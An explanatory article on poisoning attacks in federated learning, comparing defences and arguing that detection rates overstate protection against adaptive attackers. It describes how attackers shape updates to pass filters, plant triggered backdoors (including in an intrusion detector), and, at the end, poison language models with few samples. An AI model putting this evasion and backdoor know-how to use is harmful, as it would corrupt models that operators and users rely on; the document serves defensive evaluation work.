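# Why High Detection Rates Do Not Guarantee Protection from Adaptive Poisoning Attacks

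## How poisoning works and what the defences do

In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with the data or computations from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the trained model makes mistakes. Anyone who trains a model on contributions from outsiders faces this risk. Federated learning depends on such contributions because a server builds the shared model by combining updates that many clients (phones, hospitals, banks) compute on their own data.

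Researchers have proposed many defences. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on them from leading venues alone. Researchers often judge a defence by its detection rate, the share of malicious updates, clients or data points that it flags. A high rate does not guarantee protection, because it depends on the attacks that the testers chose and does not measure how much harm the unflagged contributions do.

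### One round of federated learning

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines federated learning as a setting in which several entities, coordinated by a central server, solve a machine-learning problem together while each keeps its raw data local. Google uses it for the Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple uses it for the classifier that recognises "Hey Siri".

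Training proceeds in rounds, each of which *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) divides into three steps. The server first sends the current model, a vector of parameters $w$, to all or some of the clients. Each client $i$ trains the model further on its own data $D_i$ to get a local model $w_i$, then returns its update, $g_i = w_i - w$. The server merges the updates into one vector $g$ and changes the shared model to $w + \alpha g$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

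The function that turns the updates into $g$ is the aggregation rule. The standard one is federated averaging, or FedAvg, a weighted mean:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients, $|D_i|$ is the number of training examples on client $i$, and $N$ is the total number of examples across all clients. A client with twice as much data as another has twice the weight.

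A single malicious client can reverse an update computed as a mean. Suppose a model has one parameter and five clients hold equal amounts of data. Four are honest and send updates of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose mean is 1.0. The fifth is malicious and sends −9. The mean of all five is (4.0 − 9)/5 = −1.0, so the model takes a step of the intended size in the opposite direction.

The attacker can choose the result exactly. If the other four clients' updates sum to 4.0, the fifth client can force an average of $U$ by sending $5U - 4.0$. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that if the server uses any linear combination of the updates with non-zero weights, one malicious client that knows the other updates can make the output equal to any vector. A client without that knowledge can't set the output exactly, but it can still dominate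 the mean by sending a very large update.

The number of clients and how often each one returns vary widely. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues put their number at 2 to 100, and the server can identify each one and hear from it in every round. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones and other small devices, drawn from a population of a million to ten billion. A typical round uses 50 to 5,000 devices, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. Each device will probably take part only once, and the server has no identifier to recognise it by later. A defence that judges clients by their past behaviour therefore has little history to use in the cross-device setting.

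### What the attacker can change

The attacker first needs clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes attackers who create fake clients, for example with phone emulators, from attackers who take over genuine devices. Researchers call both kinds of client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that Byzantine machines can send arbitrary messages, may know the whole system, including the learning algorithm, and can collude. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and it also covers innocent faults such as crashes and stalled computations.

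In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples on a client and lets the client train on them as usual. Label flipping is a simple case, in which the attacker might relabel pictures of cats as "dog". In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Cao and colleagues point out that model poisoning can do everything data poisoning can, because an attacker who controls the update can compute what a poisoned dataset would have produced and send that. The attacker can also send vectors, such as the −9 above, that might not result from any training.

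Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack causes errors only on inputs that contain a chosen trigger, such as a small logo in an image. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds examples with the trigger and the desired wrong label to the malicious clients' data and trains on the mixture. Averaging with honest updates would dilute the effect, so the attacker may multiply the malicious updates by a large factor before sending them.

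For an operator, a backdoor may be worse than an untargeted attack, because a general loss of accuracy shows up in any routine test and a backdoor does not. Khan and colleagues call backdoors much weaker because they affect only a subset of inputs, which is fair if attacks are ranked by the number of errors they cause.

### The same problem in centralised training

Poisoning affects centralised training as well as federated learning. In centralised training, one organisation collects a dataset and trains a model on it, and an attacker poisons the model by getting bad examples into that dataset. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on spam filters and recommender systems, among others. The defender has the advantage of seeing the whole dataset before training starts, so they can give each example a suspicion score, drop the examples above some threshold, and train on the rest.

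The detector on a federated server has no access to the clients' training data, as Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*. In every round, it has to check the clients' updates instead, which are long lists of numbers with no label or picture to inspect.

Data poisoning is closely related to attacks on gradients. Training converts examples into gradients, which determine how the model's parameters change, so a poisoned example that gets past the filter becomes a poisoned gradient. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites work that suggests the two kinds of attack are equivalent, even on a single machine. Detection rates have the same limit in both cases. If a filter removes 95 of 100 poisoned examples, any harm to the finished model depends on what it learns from the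 other five.

### Defences that remove contributions

Khan and colleagues sort defences by whether they filter out suspicious updates, give them less weight, or modify them to limit their size. Most of the well-known rules filter out updates, though they differ in what they remove.

**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017 and named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, keeps one update and discards all the others. It keeps the one with the closest neighbours. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and gives each update a score:

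$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \Gamma_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

The set $\Gamma_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to $g_i$, and the score is the sum of the squared distances from $g_i$ to them. The update with the lowest score becomes $g$. In the example, $f = 1$ and each score uses two neighbours. The honest updates 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 score 0.25, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.05, and the malicious −9 scores about 194, so Krum selects 1.1.

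Krum scores each update by its distances to only its nearest neighbours, which protects against collusion. If the server summed the distances to all other updates instead, one malicious client could send a vector far from the rest to pull the centre of all the vectors towards it. A second could then send a vector at that displaced centre, and the server would select it because it had the lowest sum. Under Krum, the distant vector does not count in the honest updates' scores, and the vector at the displaced centre has few close neighbours. Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number that may be malicious.

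**Multi-Krum** uses more of the clients' updates than Krum does, by averaging $m$ updates with low scores. In the 2017 version, the server selects one update by Krum, removes it from the list and repeats the procedure. Bareilles and colleagues use a simpler version that scores all the updates once and averages the $m$ lowest. They find that practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum to Krum. With $m = 3$, the example gives the mean of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which is 1.1, and excludes the honest 0.7 along with the −9. Multi-Krum leaves out $n - m$ updates in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking, so exclusion is weak evidence that a client is malicious.

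The **coordinate-wise median** and the **trimmed mean** treat each parameter separately. Yin and colleagues analysed both for Byzantine-robust learning in 2018. The median takes the middle of the clients' values. The trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the rest; $k$ should be at least the number of malicious clients and must be less than half of all clients. For the five numbers above, the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean with $k = 1$ drops −9 and 1.2 and gives 0.93.

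These two rules remove individual values rather than whole clients. In a model with a million parameters, a client's values may be kept at some parameters and removed at others, so the server gets no list of suspects. The output can also be a vector that no client sent. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model does not change, although the mean would have moved it a little in all three directions. The more the honest clients' data differ (their heterogeneity), the more the choice of rule matters, even without an attacker.

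**FLDetector** removes whole clients based on their history. *FLDetector* (2022) argues that robust aggregation resists only a small number of malicious clients in practice, and aims to handle a large number. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the method relies on the observation that honest clients follow the training procedure on their own data, while malicious clients craft models that are inconsistent from one round to the next.

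The server therefore predicts each client's update by taking the client's previous update and adding a correction for how the shared model has changed since then. The correction uses an estimate of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how gradients change with the parameters. If the prediction is 0.8, a client that sends 0.7 has an error of 0.1, and one that sends −0.9 has an error of 1.7. A client's suspicion score is its average error over recent rounds; *FedSECA* (2024), which includes FLDetector among its comparison methods, uses a window of ten rounds. The server then uses the gap statistic to estimate how many clusters the scores form. If there is more than one, it splits the clients into two groups with k-means and keeps the group with the lower scores.

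*Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which proposes a competing detector, argues that this design's single Hessian estimate is hard to fit to all honest clients when their data differ widely, and that averaging over past rounds suits a fixed set of malicious clients better than clients who turn malicious midway. Both objections follow from the way the score works, so they do not depend on the competitor's own tests. Any history-based method also has no past updates to use in the first round. *SecureAFL* (2026), a defence for training in which clients report at different times, relies on past updates too, and its server falls back on clipping in that round.

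### Defences that weigh down or limit contributions

**Norm clipping**, also called norm bounding, accepts every update but caps its length. The server sets a threshold $\tau$. If the length $\lVert g_i \rVert$ of an update exceeds $\tau$, the server multiplies the update by $\tau / \lVert g_i \rVert$, which shortens it to $\tau$ and keeps its direction. The server then takes the ordinary mean. The intuition, according to Mozaffari and colleagues, is that a poisoned update has to be long to have much effect. With $\tau = 1.2$ in the example, the four honest updates pass unchanged, −9 becomes −1.2, and the mean is 0.56. The malicious client still pulls the mean in the wrong direction, but with equal weights no client can contribute more than $\tau / n$ to it in one round, which is 0.24 here.

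**FLTrust**, from 2020, gives the server an opinion of its own. The operator collects a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and in each round the server trains on it just as a client would. This yields a reference update $g_0$. The server compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, and sets a negative result to zero. The outcome is a trust score:

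$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle g_i, g_0 \rangle}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_0 \rVert}\right)$$

Next it rescales every update to the length of $g_0$, and finally it averages the rescaled updates with the trust scores as weights:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i TS_i \cdot \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

An example needs two parameters, because in one dimension an update can only point in the same direction as the reference or the opposite one. Let the reference be (1, 0). A client that sends (2, 0) gets a score of 1, and the server shortens its update to (1, 0). A client that sends (3, 4) gets a score of 0.6, and the server shortens its update from length 5 to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8). A client that sends (−5, 0) gets a score of 0 and has no influence. The average, weighted by score, is (0.85, 0.30).

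FLTrust removes updates that point away from the reference, gives less weight to those that point partly elsewhere, and rescales all of them to the same length. This lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues justify with the intuition that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients and, once enlarged, offset the malicious ones. An attacker therefore gains nothing from making an update larger and can only change its direction, but any update less than 90 degrees from the reference keeps some weight.

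The defence depends on the root dataset, which must be free of poison and must not differ too much from the clients' data. It can be small, and Cao and colleagues consider it practical to collect about 100 examples by hand. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which applies the defence to an image classifier, sets aside 1,000 images, 100 for each class, from the clean data of an earlier training stage. It also has the server apply its own update if all trust scores are zero, a case that the formula leaves undefined.

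### Detection is a decision, mitigation is an outcome

The defences differ in what they require from the operator, and in whether they accuse anyone.

| Defence | Effect on contributions | What the server needs | Does it name suspects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Removes all updates but one | A limit $f$ on malicious clients | No; it excludes honest clients as a matter of course |
| Multi-Krum | Removes all but $m$ updates | $f$ and $m$ | Only if one reads each exclusion as an accusation |
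| Coordinate-wise median | Removes all but the middle value of each parameter | Nothing further | No |
| Trimmed mean | Removes the $k$ highest and lowest values of each parameter | $k$ | No |
| FLDetector | Removes clients | Past updates from each client | Yes |
| Norm clipping | Limits length | A threshold $\tau$ | No |
| FLTrust | Weighs by direction, equalises length | A clean root dataset | Only if one counts a zero score |

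Detection means labelling each update or client as malicious or honest. A defence achieves mitigation if it leaves the final model less damaged than it would have been without the defence. Either can occur without the other, so each needs its own measure.

Norm clipping mitigates poisoning without detecting the attacker. In the example, it moved the average from −1.0 to 0.56, closer to the honest average of 1.0, but flagged no clients. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) criticises robust aggregation and clipping because they tolerate malicious clients without distinguishing them from normal ones, so the damage may build up over time. The concern is reasonable, since the client that sent −9 will be back in the next round, but a detector would not necessarily leave less damage.

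*Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) takes the opposite view, that detecting and removing malicious updates at the server can fully eliminate their negative impact. This is true of the updates the detector catches, but the ones it misses go on to the aggregation rule. If that rule is the plain mean, it places no limit on them, and they are limited only by what the attacker had to give up to avoid detection. An honest client with unusual data is also easy to mistake for an attacker, and if its updates are removed, the model learns less about the cases that only this client has.

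A defence can correctly reject a malicious update and still leave the model exposed to poisoning. In SecureAFL, the server checks each update as it arrives and uses the other clients' past updates to estimate what they would have sent. If the new update looks malicious, the server ignores it and aggregates only the estimates. But some of those other clients may also be malicious, and *SecureAFL* acknowledges that estimates based on their crafted updates remain adversarial and could degrade the model.

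Detecting malicious clients lets an operator exclude them permanently, investigate how they got in, or withhold any rewards for taking part. However, a detector that needs several rounds of history flags a client only after the shared model has absorbed its early updates, and excluding the client does not remove them. Repairing the model is a separate task, and methods such as *FedRecover* (2022) do this using the stored history of training.

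## Measuring detection and measuring damage

### Four measures from one table

In a test, unlike in a real deployment, the evaluator knows which clients are malicious and can compare them with the clients the detector flags. This comparison sorts the clients into the four cells of a confusion table. *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* (Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq, 2021) gives an example with 12 malicious and 10 honest clients. The detector flags eight clients, five of which are malicious.

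| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5 (true positives) | 7 (false negatives) | 12 |
| Honest | 3 (false positives) | 7 (true negatives) | 10 |

Researchers compute four common measures from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or recall | Flagged malicious clients ÷ all malicious clients | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| False positive rate | Flagged honest clients ÷ all honest clients | 3/10 = 0.30 |
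| Precision | Flagged malicious clients ÷ all flagged clients | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Detection accuracy | Correctly sorted clients ÷ all clients | 12/22 = 0.55 |

Some papers also report the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and comes to 0.50 here.

The detection rate and the false positive rate each use one row of the table. Adding honest clients to the test leaves both unchanged, as long as the detector treats each client as before. Precision and detection accuracy use both rows, so they change with the ratio of malicious to honest clients.

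Papers do not always distinguish detection rate from detection accuracy. *FLAegis* (2025) says it evaluates the "detection rate" but reports accuracy, including a value close to 0.8 in runs without malicious clients. Every error in such a run is an honest client wrongly flagged, so the detector flagged about a fifth of the honest clients. The detection rate in the strict sense is undefined for these runs because there are no malicious clients to detect.

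What the evaluator counts also matters. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* tests a detector that makes a fresh decision in every round. The server ignores a flagged client for that round only, and the reported rates are averages over all rounds. The tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, run for 1,500 rounds with 30 malicious clients in every round. At a detection rate of 0.90, 4,500 malicious updates would still reach the aggregation rule.

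Defences that weight updates also need a rule for which clients count as flagged. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) counts a client as flagged if its weight is at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$. Raising $\varepsilon$ after training can increase the detection rate without changing the weights or the resulting model.

### Why detection accuracy looks high when most clients are honest

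Let $p$ be the share of clients that are malicious, $DR$ the detection rate and $FPR$ the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{detection accuracy} = p \cdot DR + (1-p)(1-FPR)$$

A detector that flags nobody has $DR = 0$ and $FPR = 0$, so its accuracy is $1-p$. Khan and colleagues describe 20% malicious clients as a common benchmark setting. At that share, this useless detector has an accuracy of 0.80.

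A detector that flags nobody is far more accurate when the share of compromised clients is realistic. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that papers on attacks assume up to 25% compromised clients and papers on defences up to 50%. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% means 250 million phones. The paper treats shares of 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning as practical, and at those shares the detector's accuracy would be 0.999 and 0.9999.

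Attackers can still do considerable damage at those shares. In their tests on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered the accuracy of a plainly averaged model from 83.4% to 73.4%. Data poisoning by ten times as many clients lowered it only to 81.4%. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but the data poisoning result supports this better than the ten-point loss from model poisoning does.

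Real detectors sometimes flag almost nobody. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* tests FLDetector on the STL-10 image dataset with 30% malicious clients, some of which try to lower accuracy while others plant a backdoor. It reports a detection accuracy of 0.70, a false positive rate of 1.00 and a false negative rate of 0.00, but those error rates would imply an accuracy of 0.30. The paper appears to have swapped the two error columns, since a detector that flags no one would score exactly 0.70. The same correction makes most of the other rows consistent. It also means that FLTrust missed 60% of the malicious clients on FEMNIST under another attack, despite a detection accuracy of 0.82.

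One version of the paper's own detector, SafeFL-ML, flags half of all clients in each round by design. When 30% of clients are malicious, it must wrongly flag at least 20% of all clients, so its accuracy cannot exceed 0.80. Yet the table also lists values up to 1.00 for it. The figures still illustrate the arithmetic, but they are a poor basis for ranking defences.

Precision, by contrast, falls sharply when attackers are rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a review of common errors in that field, describes a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. With 100 harmless cases for each attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. The review recommends precision and recall for rare events, but warns that both measures mislead if attacks are more common in the test than in the real setting.

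Tests of federated learning defenses usually make a large share of clients malicious, which raises a detector's precision. If a detector has a constant detection rate of 0.95 and a constant false positive rate of 0.05, and 300 of 1,000 clients are malicious, it flags 285 malicious clients and 35 honest ones, for a precision of 0.89. If only one of the 1,000 is malicious, it flags about 50 honest clients and probably the malicious one, so only about one in 54 flagged clients is malicious. An operator who relied on the 0.89 figure to ban flagged clients in the second case would mostly ban honest ones.

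### Measuring harm to the model

None of these measures involves the trained model. To measure harm, the evaluator trains the defended model while the attack is running, then tests it on clean inputs to get its accuracy under attack. The evaluator also needs the undefended model's accuracy, both without an attack and under the same attack. Without the second of these, the evaluator cannot tell whether a good score is due to the defence or to a weak attack.

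Write $A_0$ for the undefended model's clean performance, $U_a$ for its performance under attack $a$, and $D_a$ for the defended model's performance under the same attack. Then

$$\text{mitigation of attack } a = D_a - U_a$$

$$\text{residual damage} = A_0 - \min_a D_a$$

Residual damage is measured under the most harmful attack tested because the attacker chooses which attack to use. It includes any damage the defence itself causes when there is no attack, since the comparison is with an undefended model trained on clean data. It also depends on which attacks are tested, and adding one can raise the figure but not lower it.

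Defending a model against poisoning can lower its accuracy. Al Mallah and colleagues used ten clients, some of which sent random vectors, to train a model to recognise handwritten digits. After 58 rounds, the model's accuracy was 0.75 with no defence, 0.72 with a detector that removed suspicious clients from the start, and 0.82 with the same detector switched on after ten rounds. They argue that a detector used too early removes many honest clients and misses many malicious ones. The experiment was small, so the drop from 0.75 to 0.72 may be chance, but a detection rate would not show such a drop even if it were real.

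Overall accuracy hides harm to rare classes. Macro-F1 is more sensitive to this harm because it is the plain average of the F1 scores for every class the model can output. A class with 1,000 examples counts as much as one with 100,000, so a poor macro-F1 may come from a few small classes.

Evaluating a backdoor defence also requires the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. A clean model, one that has not been attacked, will also sometimes give that output by mistake. The residual damage from a backdoor is therefore the attack success rate with the defence in place minus the clean model's rate on the same inputs.

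### An experiment that separates the two

*PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) reports measures of both detection and damage for one defence. The shared model is an intrusion detector for oilfield networks that sorts traffic into a normal class and 14 types of network attack. The defence, also called PVBRF-ID, filters the sites' updates to this model. Below, "detection rate" refers to poisoned updates, and macro-F1 measures how well the model sorts traffic.

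PVBRF-ID uses two servers so that neither has to see a site's update. Each site splits its update into two parts that look random on their own and sends one to each server. Together the servers compute whether the update passes two tests, and they learn only whether to accept it. As in FLTrust, they compare it with a reference update $r$ from a clean root dataset. (A reference taken from earlier aggregates would be open to capture by the attackers.) The servers accept update $g_i$ if

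$$\lVert g_i \rVert \le 3.5\,\lVert r \rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(g_i, r) \ge -0.3$$

The limit on length is loose. In a calibration run, the median honest update was 1.22 times as long as the reference, and the longest was 2.07 times. The limit on direction admits updates up to about 107 degrees from the reference, including some that point slightly backwards, which FLTrust would give no weight. This tolerance is meant to accommodate honest sites with unusual traffic. The servers then average the accepted updates.

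The experiment used Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of industrial network traffic, divided unevenly among ten simulated sites. Training ran for 30 rounds, and the figures are means over ten random seeds, each with its own division of the data.

| Attack | Malicious sites | Malicious updates rejected | Macro-F1, plain averaging | Macro-F1, PVBRF-ID | Attack success rate, PVBRF-ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
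| None | 0 of 10 | – | 0.706 | 0.708 | – |
| Label flip | 2 of 10 | 90% | 0.673 | 0.695 | – |
| Adaptive | 3 of 10 | 0% | 0.046 | 0.571 | – |
| Plain backdoor | 2 of 10 | Backdoor passed the filter | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.000 |

**Label flip.** The malicious sites relabelled every class as the next one on the list. The filter rejected 90% of their updates, but the attack it stopped was not serious. Plain averaging without the filter lost only 0.033 macro-F1, of which the filter recovered 0.022. When the malicious sites instead relabelled all attack traffic as normal, the filter rejected 87% of their updates, and the undefended loss was 0.017.

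In a more extreme case from *BRFID* (2026), another study of intrusion detection, one of three clients flipped labels, but the accuracy of the undefended shared model stayed stable. The accuracy of the attacker's local model fell from 0.9996 to 0.8433 at the highest poisoning rate. A server could easily detect such a client but would gain almost nothing by removing it. Label flipping is still a popular test, and Khan and colleagues count it among the simple attacks that 40% of the defence papers they surveyed rely on.

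In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows the reference and both limits. Each malicious site sends an update at 95% of the permitted length, with a cosine of −0.28, just inside the limit, and otherwise chooses the update to increase the model's error. Macro-F1 was 0.571 with the filter and 0.046 without it, a benefit that the detection rate does not reflect, because the filter rejected none of these updates.

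The limits reduce the damage a malicious update can do even when they don't detect it. If the reference has length 1, a malicious update has length 3.3 and a cosine of −0.28 with the reference, so it pushes the model back along the reference direction by only 0.93. An attacker free to choose the direction could push the model back by the full 3.3. The experiment supports this explanation, because a version that tested only length collapsed to 0.039 under a loss-increasing attack from three sites.

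The protection was still only partial. A macro-F1 of 0.571 is 0.135 below that of the clean undefended model, so the attackers still reduced the score by about a fifth. When the servers also capped the length of every accepted update at that of the reference, macro-F1 rose to 0.641 and the remaining loss fell to 0.065, even though the attackers' updates still passed both tests.

**Plain backdoor.** The malicious sites set three features of half their attack traffic to a fixed value, the trigger, and relabelled that traffic as normal. The model classified almost all triggered attack traffic as normal, so an intruder who knew the trigger could get past the intrusion detector at will. Macro-F1 fell only from 0.708 to 0.693, which on its own would suggest that the attack had failed. Aljumaily and colleagues explain that the backdoor updates passed both tests because they were short and well aligned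 with the reference.

Which defence performs best also depends on the measure. Multi-Krum had the highest macro-F1 under the adaptive attack, 0.693. The backdoor attack's success rate against it averaged 0.401, with near-total success in some runs and almost none in others. The trimmed mean had a lower macro-F1 under the adaptive attack, 0.597, but reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.054.

PVBRF-ID could weaken the backdoor only by also worsening the model's performance on clean data. Clipping, random noise and a limit on each parameter of the average together cut attack success to 0.150, meaning that about one in seven triggered attack flows still passed as normal, and clean macro-F1 fell to 0.680. Doubling the noise lowered attack success to 0.091 and clean macro-F1 to 0.615.

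*PVBRF-ID* is a preprint, and its results may not carry over to other settings because they come from one dataset and a very small model (2,319 parameters). Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with rival rules is also uneven. They built the adaptive attack for PVBRF-ID's own tests, while multi-Krum and the trimmed mean faced only a scaled update that increases the model's error. Multi-Krum's 0.693 is therefore not evidence that it would withstand an attack designed for it. The gap between detection and damage does not depend on that comparison, since it appears when the same filter is compared with plain averaging.

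Two features of the experiment limit how far even the damage figures can be trusted. The team set the filter's limits using the same data it used to report results, a practice that *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* identifies as a source of inflated results. The team's first adaptive attacker was also too weak, because it kept to a cosine of 0.02 and never used the tolerance for backward-pointing updates. The corrected attacker lowered macro-F1 by another 0.075 with three malicious sites, and a better attacker might lower it further.

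### What false positives cost

Al Mallah and colleagues argue that a high detection rate matters more than high precision, because losing some honest clients does less harm than letting malicious ones through to the aggregation rule. *PVBRF-ID* allows a partial check of this claim, since it reports how often the filter rejected honest sites when there was no attack. The table gives these rejection rates at different limits on length, for the third of sites whose traffic most resembles the root dataset and the third whose traffic resembles it least.

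| Rule | Honest updates rejected | Accepted, most typical third | Accepted, least typical third | Clean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVBRF-ID, limit 1.5 × reference | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% | 0.688 |
| PVBRF-ID, limit 2.5 × reference | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% | 0.703 |
| PVBRF-ID, limit 3.5 × reference | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.708 |
| PVBRF-ID, limit 5.0 × reference | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 0.708 |
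| Multi-Krum | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% | 0.690 |

Multi-Krum's 30% follows from its settings, which keep seven of the ten updates in every round.

The overall score gives Al Mallah and colleagues some support. The tightest limit rejected 43.5% of honest updates but lowered macro-F1 by only 0.020. However, the rejections fell mostly on atypical sites, where the filter accepted only a third of updates. Those sites hold traffic that the others lack, and access to that traffic is the main reason to train together. Sites training alone averaged a macro-F1 of 0.536, compared with 0.706 for the shared model. At one site chosen for comparison, the shared model raised recall for password attacks from 0.38 to 0.61. Evaluators should report false positive rates separately for typical and atypical clients, because a single rate hides the difference between them.

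Tightening the limit on direction reduced the damage from adaptive attackers but did not improve detection. Raising the minimum cosine from −0.3 to 0 increased the share of honest updates rejected in clean runs from 0.9% to 16.5%, and late in training the filter was rejecting about a third of them. The detection rate stayed at zero because the adaptive attackers moved to a cosine of 0.02. With three malicious sites, macro-F1 still rose from 0.571 to 0.640 because the attackers could no longer submit updates with a negative cosine.

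## Working out what the missed attackers can do

An operator who has only a detection rate can estimate how many malicious updates will escape detection and how far they could move the model. The least reliable assumption behind this estimate is that the updates that escape resemble the ones in the test.

### How many updates escape

The clients, rates and lengths in the next few paragraphs are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose a server hears from 80 honest and 20 malicious clients in every round, and its detector catches 95% of malicious updates. On average, 20 × 0.05 = 1 malicious update escapes per round. If the detector misses each update independently of the others, the chance of at least one escape among $m$ malicious clients is

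$$P(\text{at least one escapes}) = 1 - DR^{\,m}$$

where $DR$ is the detection rate. Here that is $1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$, so something gets through in about two rounds out of three. A detection rate of 0.99 lowers the figure to 18%. Over 100 rounds, even the better detector is practically certain to miss something, and federated training on phones runs for 500 rounds or more.

### How far an escaped update moves the model

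Suppose the detector flags no honest clients and the server takes a plain mean. If one malicious update escapes detection and is averaged with 80 honest ones, its weight is 1/81, or about 1.2%. It moves the mean by that weight times its length. If honest updates have length 1, an escaped update of length 81 moves the mean by 1, slightly more than all the honest updates combined could move it if they pointed in the same direction. If the server clips every update to length 1, the same client moves the mean by at most about 0.012.

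With a clipping threshold $\tau$ and $h$ accepted honest clients, the average push per round is at most

$$\frac{m(1-DR)\,\tau}{h + m(1-DR)}$$

Without a detector, the 20 malicious clients could push the clipped mean by 20/100 = 0.2 per round. The detector reduces this push about 16-fold, provided it catches 95% of what the attackers send.

A small push can add up. At 0.012 per round, always in the same direction and with a learning rate of 1, the model moves by 12.3 over 1,000 rounds. Honest clients will resist if the movement makes the model worse on their own data. Let $x_t$ be the distance the model has moved in the attacker's direction by round $t$, and suppose honest updates pull it back by $\kappa x_t$ on average. With one escaped update per round,

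$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\tau - 80\,\kappa\, x_t}{81}$$

The model stops moving where the two forces balance, at $x = \tau/(80\kappa)$. With $\tau = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, it settles at 0.125 within about 50 rounds. With $\kappa = 0$, nothing opposes the push, and the model reaches the full 12.3 after 1,000 rounds.

Training by honest clients tends to correct the damage from untargeted attacks, because these attacks raise the error on data that honest clients hold. It does little to remove a backdoor, because honest clients have no examples with the trigger. A low escape rate is therefore less reassuring for backdoors than for attacks on overall accuracy.

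### Why the escapes are not a random sample

The 64% figure is correct only if misses are independent, which is unlikely when the attackers coordinate. If all 20 malicious clients send nearly the same update, the detector will tend to catch all of them or none. An average of one escape per round could then mean that all 20 updates get through in 5% of rounds and none get through in the rest. In the rounds when they get through, the attackers hold a fifth of the weight. A trimmed mean that drops five values at each end could discard a single escaped update, but not all 20.

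A more serious problem is that the attacker chooses what to send. The detection rate from a test is an average over the attacks in that test:

$$DR = \sum_a q_a\, DR_a$$

Here $q_a$ is the share of the test's malicious updates that come from attack $a$, and $DR_a$ is the detection rate for that attack. The testers set the shares. If 95% of the malicious updates are crude and the detector catches all of them, while the other 5% are subtle and it catches none, the reported rate is 0.95. An attacker who learns this will send only subtle updates, and the same detector's rate will fall to zero. Aljumaily and colleagues observed a fall nearly as steep, from 90% for label flipping to zero for updates built to pass their filter.

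The attacker can also change who delivers the poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites a federated learning experiment on language models in which the poisoned examples, under 10% of the training data, were spread across benign clients. The backdoor worked more than 85% of the time, and defences calibrated to catch malicious clients missed it. Filters on centralised datasets are also vulnerable. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack that beat dataset-level defences it describes as unrealistically strong.

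Expected damage also depends on the average harm of the malicious updates that get through the filter, which can differ greatly from the average for all malicious updates in a test. A filter on length removes the longest updates from careless attackers and leaves the mildest, but an attacker who knows the limit will send updates that are as harmful as it allows. The arithmetic above is therefore only a rough check on measured damage.

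### When the count matters more than the share

So far, damage has depended on the attackers' share of the average. For some backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned examples matters more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, though some of the smaller models had half or double that amount.

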